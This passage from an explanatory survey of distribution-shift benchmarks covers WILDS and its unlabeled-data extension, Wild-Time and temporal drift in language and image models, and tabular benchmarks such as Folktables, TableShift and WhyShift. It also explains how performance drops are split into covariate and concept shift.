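| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

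Outside CivilComments, ERM has the highest score on every dataset except iWildCam, where CORAL is ahead by 1.8 points. Some methods score far below ERM, such as IRM, which falls to 8.2% on RxRx1. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did badly on iWildCam because the usual estimate of its penalty can be biased when some domains are small.

The comparison somewhat favours ERM because Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights. But on Camelyon17 and FMoW, tuning selected the smallest weight tried for both CORAL and IRM, which suggests that the penalties were not helping.

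On CivilComments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% but lowered average accuracy by about two points. Most of this gain comes from balancing the classes. When Koh and colleagues trained with ERM but drew toxic and harmless comments equally often, worst-group accuracy was 69.2%, without any use of identity labels. The gains from CORAL and IRM also come from resampling. Both drew equally from four groups (toxic or not, with or without a mention of Black people), and this resampling alone gave 66.2%, about the same as with either penalty. Balancing the data also accounts for most of the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it doesn't help on every dataset. On iWildCam, giving every species equal weight lowered macro F1 from 31.0 to 26.2.

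### A validation set from other domains

WILDS includes a validation set for model selection, drawn from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, such as the 32 extra cameras or the fourth hospital. Researchers can use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training without looking at the test domains.

Koh and colleagues compared model selection on unseen domains with selection on familiar ones, using ERM on six datasets. Selecting on unseen domains raised the out-of-distribution score from 65.8% to 70.3% on Camelyon17, from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam and from 31.9% to 32.8% on FMoW, and made no difference on the other three. In DomainBed, by contrast, validation on the training domains worked better for ERM. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. Leaving out one of three art styles removes much of the training data's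 variety, while leaving out 32 of 323 cameras removes little.

The method still depends on accuracy in the validation domains predicting accuracy in the test domains, which it did not do on Camelyon17. CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2% at the validation hospital, slightly above ERM's 84.9%. At the test hospital they scored 59.5% and 64.2%, well below ERM's 70.3%, so a researcher who chose by validation accuracy would have picked one of the two worst methods.

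The reported drop in accuracy also depends on the data used to select the model. When Koh and colleagues selected the Camelyon17 model using validation data from the training hospitals rather than from a new hospital, its in-distribution accuracy was 98.7% instead of 93.2%, and the drop was 33 percentage points instead of 23.

### How shifts compound in FMoW

FMoW's two shifts are much worse together than either is alone. The table gives ERM's accuracy by region:

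| | Test images from before 2013 | Test images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Accuracy in Africa more than halves over time, but only a test across both region and time reveals this. Comparing regions on data from before 2013 would show no problem in Africa, which has the second-highest accuracy in that period. Comparing only average accuracy over time would show a modest drop, from 59.7% to 53.0%.

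A shortage of training images can't fully explain Africa's loss of accuracy, because Oceania also has few and loses much less. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. The mix of categories also differs, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes among the African images. They also considered a new satellite sensor, in use from 2014, as a possible cause, but accuracy declined gradually rather than falling sharply when it arrived.

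PovertyMap has a milder version of the same pattern. Moving to new countries lowers the overall correlation by 0.04 and the worse of the urban and rural correlations by 0.12. On Amazon, however, the weakest results are similar whether or not the users are new, so compounding needs to be tested for rather than assumed.

### Unlabeled data in WILDS 2.0

Labels are expensive, but cameras, satellites and hospital scanners produce unlabeled images all the time. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets. They left out Py150, because a line of code already contains the next token and so is never unlabeled, and RxRx1, because unlabeled images are not usually available for that task. This update is called WILDS 2.0. The project's website, WILDS, states that the labeled data and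 scores are unchanged, so earlier results remain comparable. (The two papers nevertheless count Amazon's users differently, with 2,586 in the first and 3,920 in the second.)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested three ways of using the extra data:

- CORAL and DANN push the features of labeled and unlabeled examples towards the same distribution.
- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student are *self-training* methods, in which a model labels the new examples itself and then trains on its own answers.
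- SwAV (for images) and masked language modeling (for text) first train the network on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, and then fine-tune it on the labeled data.

Each method was tuned separately on each dataset. The last column below gives ERM's score when it also trained on the true labels of the "unlabeled" examples, where those labels existed.

| Dataset | Source of the unlabeled data | ERM | Best method with unlabeled data | ERM with the true labels |
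|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | other cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 | test hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | – |
| FMoW | test years | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| PovertyMap | test countries | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
| GlobalWheat | test sessions | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | test scaffolds | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
| CivilComments | other comments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 |
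| Amazon | test users | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) | 56.4 |

Unlabeled data clearly helped on only two datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Even on those, CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did worse than ERM. On Camelyon17, SwAV also reduced the standard deviation across runs to 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for ERM.

More than half of the overall improvement on Camelyon17 needed no unlabeled data. ERM's score rose from 70.8% to 82.0% when Sagawa, Koh and colleagues randomly altered the images during training. The alterations include colour changes, which resemble the differences in stain between hospitals. Such alterations are harder to design for molecules or text, and cropping a wheat photo can cut off the objects the model has to find. This may be one reason the methods that rely on them did not succeed elsewhere.

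The same methods, apart from CORAL, beat ERM when Sagawa, Koh and colleagues ran them on DomainNet's shift from photos to sketches, so faulty code probably does not explain the poor results on WILDS. This is also direct evidence that success on a shift in artistic style does not carry over to field data. FixMatch did very well on DomainNet but scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17.

True labels helped far more than any method. On iWildCam, labels for about 819,000 photos from 3,215 other cameras, none of them in the test set, raised macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0. This is an argument for ecologists with limited budgets to label photos from more cameras before trying a new algorithm. On FMoW, labels raised the score from 34.8% to 58.7%, but they came from the test years, so the model no longer faced the same shift.

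### Comparing scores in 2026

Koh and colleagues set rules to keep results comparable. Entries on the main leaderboard should use the standard network and no outside data, while pretrained models and other designs belong on a separate leaderboard. Camelyon17 has two leaderboards of its own, one of which bars pretraining and colour changes. Even within the project, the result for ERM on Camelyon17 can be 70% or 82%, depending on whether the training images were altered.

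Later papers often change the setup further. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that trains a separate classifier for each training domain. For a new camera, the method combines the classifiers from the training cameras whose photos look most similar. On iWildCam, the paper uses 64 training cameras instead of 243 and a loss that gives rare species more weight. ERM's macro F1 in this setup is 11.2, compared with 31.0 in the original WILDS paper. On FMoW, the paper replaces the standard DenseNet-121 with a ResNet-50. The proposed method has the highest average accuracy of those tested, 50.2%, but the original ERM baseline reached 53.0%.

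Jiang and colleagues ran all their methods under the same conditions, so comparisons within their paper are still informative, but comparisons with scores from other papers are not. Their method's advantage also depends on which score is used. On iWildCam it has the highest accuracy, 61.7% compared with 42.3% for ERM, but on macro F1, the benchmark's official score, the two are almost level at 11.6 and 11.2.

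Descriptions of the data also vary. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which fine-tunes versions of the pretrained model CLIP, describes iWildCam as having 323 training cameras and 91 test cameras. The official version has 323 cameras in total, 48 of them in the test set. The paper also describes FMoW as split between 45 training countries and 17 held-out ones, although the official split is by year. Either the experiments used different data or the descriptions are wrong, so readers can't safely compare the paper's scores with official ones.

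Some researchers now use WILDS for purposes other than ranking methods. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate an average, such as the share of patches with tumor, from a flawed model's predictions and a few reliable labels. Their Camelyon17 model was 96.6% accurate in distribution and 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the two held-out hospitals. It estimated that 34% of patches there had tumor, but the true figure is 50%. Correcting the model with 100 labeled patches gave an estimate with 28% lower mean squared error than using the 100 labels alone. The true figure is exactly 50% only because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes, so the experiment provides little information about how common tumors are in real slides.

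Vadlamani and colleagues apply their model to both held-out hospitals, although the official protocol reserves one of them for validation. Koh and colleagues published the exact commands, code and trained models behind their results, which researchers can use as a starting point for a comparable baseline. Readers can detect some changes to the data by checking a paper's counts against the official ones, such as 243 training cameras for iWildCam and 85,054 test patches for Camelyon17.

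## Training on the past and testing on the future

Hospitals and cameras have no natural order, so a researcher has to choose which ones to hold out for testing. With dates, the researcher can train on everything before a certain day and test on everything after it. This split matches how models are used, because a deployed model runs on data that didn't exist when it was trained. Unlike a list of hospitals, a series of dates can also contain a trend, since change from one year to the next is often gradual. If hairstyles drift in one direction from 1950 to 1965, a model could in principle learn the trend and extend it to 1970.

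FMoW is the only WILDS dataset split by year, and its score also depends on world region. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets to study shifts over time alone. It cites a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches, which did remarkably well in 2008 but by 2013 predicted twice the actual number.

### What Wild-Time contains

Yao and colleagues set three conditions for each dataset. The examples had to have dates and suit a split into past and future, and models trained with ERM had to do much worse on the later data. The decline also had to be gradual, because models can extrapolate a trend more easily than a sudden change.

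Wild-Time excluded two candidate datasets. On weather records, a model trained only on earlier months classified rainfall almost as well as one trained on all months (46.1% and 47.6%). On measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, performance fell suddenly in the first test year. Because Wild-Time leaves out data that time barely affects, it can't show how often the passage of time harms a model.

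| Task | Input | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | US high school portrait | gender (male or female) | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | satellite image | one of 62 types of building or land use | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments | return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
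| MIMIC-Mortality | the same codes | death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | news headline | one of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | title of a research paper | one of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

The main protocol is the fixed split in the table. If $R_t$ is the model's score at time step $t$ (usually a year), the two summary scores over the test period $\mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}$ are

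$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}} R_t.$$

A streaming evaluation imitates a team that keeps updating its model. At every time step, it tests the current model on the next $K$ steps. With $R_{t,j}$ for the score of the step-$t$ model at step $j$,

$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|K}\sum_{t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{t+K} R_{t,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t}\,\min_{t<j\le t+K} R_{t,j}.$$

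On HuffPost $K$ is 3, so the 2013 model faces headlines from 2014 to 2016.

Methods such as CORAL, IRM and group DRO need separate domains to compare, but a run of years has no obvious boundaries. Yao and colleagues therefore slide a window of $L$ time steps along the training data and treat the data in each window as a domain, which turns $T$ steps into $T-L+1$ domains. HuffPost has four training years, so a two-year window gives three domains: 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. Neighbouring domains share a year, which keeps the change between them gradual.

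### Drops in performance and attempts to reduce them

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except on MIMIC-Mortality, where the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, test years | Drop | ERM on the test years after training on all years | Best of 13 methods on the test years |
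|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.5 | 94.57 | 84.25 (SWA) |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.0 | 57.80 | 54.07 (ERM) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.7 | 57.18 | 66.40 (EWC) |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.0 | 91.00 | 77.98 (CORAL) |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 9.0 | 78.11 | 71.18 (mixup) |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.8 | 52.12 | 50.40 (EWC) |

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. The paper's abstract gives 20%, which doesn't match its results. Users should usually expect smaller drops than these, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of split dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest gap.

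Performance gets worse with distance in time on FMoW-Time and the two hospital tasks, but it fluctuates on Yearbook. Models did better on Yearbook portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, and ERM averaged 79.5% but scored 63.1% on portraits from one year.

None of the other 12 methods consistently beat ERM. Some of the leads in the last column are also within the noise. For example, CORAL is five points ahead on MIMIC-Mortality, but ERM's score there had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs.

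The clearest gain is on arXiv, where four methods that train on the years in chronological order scored between 50.2% and 50.4%, compared with 45.9% for ERM. Three of them, including EWC, are designed to keep the network from forgetting earlier years. The fourth, plain fine-tuning, is not, but it scored just as well, so the benefit probably comes from training on the most recent papers last. On FMoW-Time and MIMIC-Mortality, the same four methods scored about ten points below ERM.

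Later papers divide the data differently, so their scores are hard to compare. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) cuts Yearbook into 42 two-year domains and trains on 20, while *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) uses nine domains and trains on six.

### What else changes with the date

To check whether the later data were simply harder, Yao and colleagues ran a mixed-to-test comparison like those in WILDS, with ERM trained on all years. Training on all years recovered most of the drop on five tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain those drops. But on MIMIC-Readmission, the model trained on all years did worse than the one trained only on the past (57.2% versus 61.3%), so that task's 11.7-point drop may have little to do with a shift.

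The check may overstate how much the model recovered, because the model could have trained on some of its test examples. According to the published counts, the test set contains every example from the later years, including those in the later years' training portions, and Yao and colleagues don't mention removing the overlap.

Even a clean check would show only that the later data differ, and many things can change between one date and another. The Yearbook portraits come from 128 schools in 27 states, and splitting them by year does not keep the mix of schools constant. The arXiv dataset dates papers by when their records were updated. Its yearly count rises from 69,400 in 2008 to 229,161 in 2009, then falls to 56,295 in 2010, which more likely reflects record-keeping than a burst of research. For HuffPost, Yao and colleagues kept only the categories that appear in every year, which removes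 one way that news changes. The MIMIC data at least come from a single hospital, although its patients and treatments changed.

### Language models and newer text

A cleaner way to measure the effect of time is to fix the test set and vary only the age of the training data. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) did this with language models, which learn to predict the next word. The study trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. It then tested both on other text from those two years.

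The score was *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each word, so lower is better. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 16% higher on a larger one and 8% higher on research abstracts, and the gap grew over the two years. A model about 60% larger had lower perplexity but went out of date at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control model had lower perplexity than the larger one.

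The losses were steepest on names and numbers, and larger for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 on all words. Much of this loss came from missing knowledge that the article itself could supply. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article but 76 the second time, provided the first mention was still within the text the model could use. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data up to the end of 2009.

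In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) used the same design on eight tasks, fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on labeled examples from different years. Over five years, the F1 score fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, but by only one point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

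Part of the 40-point loss on the tweets may come from a change in who was tweeting, not in how each party wrote. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. But large losses can also occur when proportions stay the same. In a task where the model had to name an article's publisher, Luu and colleagues kept the three publishers equally common in every period, and F1 still fell by about five points per time step.

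### Dated photos and web pages

Other benchmarks follow pretrained models over time. For *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) sorted 7.8 million Flickr photos from 2004–2014 into 11 equal groups by upload date. They chose ten subjects whose appearance changes, such as computers, cameras and cosplay. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, picked candidate photos, and crowd workers removed the errors.

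Lin and colleagues argue that researchers should test a model on the next period, not on held-out photos from the same one. The difference is small between consecutive periods. One of the strongest methods, for example, scored 91.9% on the same period and 90.7% on the next. The difference grows over the decade, and a model trained on the first labeled period scored 90% on that period but 82% on the last. CLEAR is still in use, and *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) trains on a version with 100 classes.

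*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) is much larger, with 12.7 billion pairs of images and captions from 2014–2022, each dated by its first appearance in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate than newer open models at matching images and captions from 2021–2022. This gap did not appear on ImageNet and its newer test sets, where the OpenAI models looked slightly more robust.

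The gap varied with the task and the source. It was wider for captions that mention COVID-19, about 1% for sorting images into ImageNet classes (4% for motor vehicles), and absent on photos from Flickr. Age isn't the only possible cause, since the two families of models also learned from different collections. Later images were also of better quality and more often showed objects in ordinary surroundings instead of centred on a white background.

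Garg and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that filtering images with CLIP favours older ones. CLEAR limits this bias by taking the same number of photos from every period, but CLIP's scores still determine which photos of cameras become candidates within each period.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 Common Crawl snapshots in sequence, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested each stage on past, current and future months. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they compared every result with that of a reference model trained on all the months. The table shows how far the perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the simplest schedule, was above the reference model's.

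| Text | Months closest to the latest training data | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch, a programming library | 0% | 19% |
| General web pages | −1% | 16% |
| Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions | 5% | 15% |
| Documentation of NumPy, an older library | 7% | 7% |
| Questions and answers about mathematics | 3% | 1% |

Model performance drops a lot over time on fast-moving subjects but not on mathematics. The best remedy also depends on the subject. Mixing old web pages back into the training data helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt with PyTorch, because many of those pages predate the library. The shares of news and Wikipedia pages in the snapshots fell sharply in 2017, so later snapshots differ in which sites they cover as well as in what people wrote on them.

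### Models without a clear cutoff

Splitting by date requires knowing when the training data end, which is often unclear for commercial language models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within a single model, and gaps of months to years between the cutoffs companies state and those tests detect.

Performance can also start to fall on material from well before the cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested code generation across 29 versions of software libraries. Scores stayed flat on material that is stable across versions, but on material that changes, they fell towards the newest releases, even for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose stated cutoffs are later than every release. The drop probably occurred because little code using the newest versions existed when the models were trained. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar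 pattern for medical guidelines, with a roughly linear decline by year and no sharp fall at the cutoff. Recall of major world events held up better in *TiEBe* (2025). It was fairly stable for 2015–2022, but most models refused more questions about the latest period.

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model on newer text, so they can't make a control model like Lazaridou and colleagues'. *NeoQA* (2025) attributed a decline over time in scores on weekly news quizzes mainly to missing knowledge but could not rule out a change in the questions. Models may also do well on old questions because the answers were in their training data. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after their training cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 points for Opus 5.5 and 24 for Grok 4.7. With only 56 puzzles from after the cutoff, three of the nine drops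 exceed twice their standard error.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about research papers from a 26-month period and tested eight leading models on them. Scores on these questions did not decline after the cutoff, but scores on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers did.

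## Tabular data across states, hospitals and years

Hospitals, banks and government agencies keep many of their records as tables, with a row for each person and a column for each recorded fact. A model for such data usually predicts one column from the others. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, are often at least as accurate as neural networks on this task. Common versions are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Any model can use only the facts that somebody chose to record, which affects the kinds of shift that occur in tabular data.

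### Census data by state and year

More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness used the same table, UCI Adult, which describes 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement called Folktables, built from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households each year. The five Folktables tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, has the same address as a year earlier, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has separate data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. That makes 255 datasets per task and, according to *ShapShift* (2026), 32,385 possible pairs of datasets for studying shift.

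Ding and colleagues found that when they trained a model on one state and tested it on another, accuracy rose or fell unpredictably. An income model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on data from 2018.

Higher accuracy in a new state doesn't necessarily mean that the model suits that state. On UCI Adult, a simple model classified 85% of people correctly overall but 92.7% of women, because nearly all the women earned less than $50,000. Accuracy could rise in a state with few high earners for the same reason. No model can be perfectly accurate, because the columns don't fully determine a person's income. On national data from 2018, boosted trees reached 79.7% accuracy on the income task, compared with 63.1% for always predicting the more common answer. On the address task, they reached 75.7%, compared with 73.6% for the same baseline.

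### TableShift's fifteen tasks

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The table shows how often the answer is "yes" in the ID and OOD test sets, and how many points of accuracy a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model lost.

| What the model predicts | Source | Training domain | Test domain | "Yes" labels, ID and OOD | Drop |
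|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | online tutoring | about 700 schools | 10 other schools | 69.5%, 43.7% | 34.5 |
| Borrower falls 90 days behind | credit records | better risk scores | worse risk scores | 25.5%, 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | census survey | people without disabilities | people with disabilities | 22.4%, 63.6% | 14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Department of Education | most types of college | six other types | 12.7%, 31.1% | 11.2 |
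| Death in hospital | intensive care | other insurance | Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5%, 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | intensive care | first 47 hours of stay | later hours | 1.2%, 7.5% | 6.1 |
| Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | hospital records | other admissions | emergency room | 41.6%, 49.4% | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in a child | health survey | higher incomes | near or below the poverty line | 2.9%, 8.0% | 5.1 |
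| Diabetes | health survey | white, non-Hispanic | all other groups | 12.7%, 17.4% | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | health survey | normal weight or under | overweight or obese | 40.2%, 58.4% | 4.4 |
| Stay of more than three days | intensive care | other insurance | Medicare | 39.8%, 45.6% | 3.4 |
| Voting for president | election survey | rest of the US | South | 80.4%, 75.4% | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | census survey | other regions | East South Central | 19.1%, 22.0% | 2.4 |
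| Unemployment | census survey | high school or more | less than high school | 3.4%, 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Income above $56,000 | census survey | other regions | New England | 32.1%, 39.8% | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which tuned boosted trees had a statistically significant gap. Where a realistic split was obvious and lowered accuracy by at least one point, they used it. Otherwise they took a plausible variable, tried each of its values as the test domain and kept the one with the largest drop. The sepsis data come from two hospitals, but splitting by hospital produced no gap, so they split by length of stay. TableShift, like Wild-Time, therefore can't be used to measure how often such shifts do harm.

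### Ordinary baselines and robustness methods

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, tuning each with 100 trials and validating on the training domains. Four were ordinary baselines (the three tree methods and a plain neural network), and five were neural networks designed for tables. The other ten were robustness methods, including group DRO, CORAL, IRM and two methods for handling changes in label frequency.

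ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. No method consistently beat the tree baselines. Gardner and colleagues calculated each method's OOD accuracy as a percentage of the best result on each task. By this measure, CatBoost averaged 99.4%, XGBoost 96.4%, group DRO 96.2% and IRM 91.0%.

They also report weak evidence that some robustness methods narrow the gap, though only by lowering ID accuracy. The narrowing seems to be largely an artefact of averaging over different tasks. CatBoost fell from 86.2% to 79.4% and group DRO only from 83.2% to 79.1%, but group DRO's average leaves out the tutoring task, which has by far the largest drop, because the number of schools made training impractical. On the nine tasks that both averages include, the published scores give an average drop of 3.5 points for CatBoost, 4.1 for group DRO and 4.0 for the plain neural network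 on which group DRO is built.

### Changes in label frequency

Gardner and colleagues measured label shift as the squared difference between the shares of "yes" labels,

$$\Delta_y = (\bar{y}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{y}_{\text{OOD}})^2,$$

which is 0.17 for public health insurance and below 0.01 for most tasks. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy gap (other parts of the paper give 0.70 and 0.71). Their measures of covariate and concept shift had no clear relation to the gap.

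Some of this correlation follows arithmetically from how common each label is. On the blood lead task, nearly every method scored 97.1% in distribution and 92.0% out of distribution. A rule that always answers "no" would get the same scores, because 2.9% of the children in the first group and 8.0% in the second have high lead levels. Most methods on the sepsis task also matched a constant answer, as did XGBoost on the credit task, where its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 43.1%. In these cases, the drop reflects a change in how common the outcome is rather than in how well the model recognizes it.

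A change in label frequency is also more an effect of the shift than its cause. In the credit task, the test borrowers have worse risk scores, and people with worse scores miss more payments, so the change in inputs is enough to change the label frequency. This may be why the two methods designed for label shift did not remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy on both test sets.

### Missing variables

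Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, argue that large performance drops on tabular data come mostly from concept shift, because tables leave out variables that affect the label. Two people can have the same age, job, education and working hours, but the one in California earns more than $50,000 and the one in Puerto Rico earns less. The label is defined the same way in both places, but the table leaves out local wage levels and economic conditions, so the best prediction for the same row differs.

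When the correct label for the same row differs between two states, a model without the variable that explains the difference must do worse in at least one of them. Image benchmarks rarely have this problem because their labels usually come from people looking at the image, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determines the label. One model can therefore, in principle, do well on both photos and sketches. PovertyMap in WILDS is an exception among image benchmarks because its wealth labels come from household surveys.

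For their benchmark, WhyShift, Liu and colleagues used three Folktables tasks and two traffic datasets. They tested 22 methods, each with 200 combinations of settings. The last column shows how well accuracy in the training domain predicts accuracy in the test domain across these models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Task | Shift | Drop for XGBoost | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
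|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017, New York | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
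| Income | younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Concept shift accounted for more than half of the performance drop in 87% of the 169 domain pairs where the drop exceeded eight points. These were large drops between places, so the finding may not apply to other shifts. In five common tabular datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It made only slightly more errors than a model trained on the smallest group.

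The weak fits are consistent with TableShift's correlation of 0.81. TableShift pooled 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one domain tends to be easy in the other, while Liu and colleagues compared models within a single shift. The two papers disagree about causes. Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift may explain most of what label frequency does not. But their measure of concept shift, unlike Liu and colleagues' method, never uses the test labels. It compares a network's internal responses to the two sets of inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how labels depend on inputs.

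### How to decompose a drop

The method comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares the two domains only on inputs that are common in both, which avoids the problem that concept shift has no clear value where inputs don't overlap. For a model trained in one state and used in another, it works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out rows from the training state and on labeled rows from the new state.
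2. Pool the rows and train a second classifier to guess, from the inputs alone, which state each row came from.
3. Use its guesses to reweight both sets of rows towards a *shared distribution* of inputs, $s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input distributions in the training state and the new state. People who are common in both states get the most weight.
4. Measure accuracy again on each reweighted set. The inputs now match, so any remaining difference comes from the labels.

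In an invented example, a model predicts income for three groups of people:

| | Share in training state | Share in new state | Share in shared distribution | Accuracy in training state | Accuracy in new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Office workers | 40% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Farmers | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 86% in the training state and 69% in the new one, a drop of 17 points. On the shared distribution, it is 85% with the training state's labels and 75% with the new state's labels. The drop then splits into three parts:

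$$\underbrace{86-85}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{85-75}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{75-69}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}} = 1 + 10 + 6.$$

The first and last parts are covariate shift. One point comes from a higher share of office workers, who were already harder to classify than students, and six come mainly from farmers, who were not in the training data. The middle ten points are concept shift, because the model misclassifies more office workers in the new state even though their rows look the same.

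### A remedy for each cause

Cai and colleagues tried a different remedy for each part, using census data to predict whether a person has a job:

| Main cause of the drop | Remedy | Test case | Accuracy in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | reweight the existing training data | training data with too many people aged 25 or under | 69% to 80% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | collect labeled examples of them | training data with nobody over 25 | 66% to 73% |
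| Changed relation | add the missing variable, or collect labels in the new place | West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out | 61% to 70% |

They built these cases with known causes. In the third, they removed education from the data and then put it back, but an analyst with a real concept shift has to guess which variable is missing.

Liu and colleagues tried this for the move from California to Puerto Rico. They found that models trained in the two places disagreed most about college-educated workers in fields such as management, finance and education. Since many of these jobs depend on communication, they added a column for English proficiency, which the census survey records but the Folktables income task leaves out. XGBoost's drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but the column did not help in South Dakota. The gain in Puerto Rico doesn't prove that language causes the income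 gap. Weak English is common there and probably goes with lower pay in California, so the column could improve predictions even if wages in Puerto Rico were low for other reasons.

A diagnosis also makes collecting labels more effective. Adding 250 labeled people from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 at random. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar search, first for subgroups with a large loss and then for the variables that explain it.

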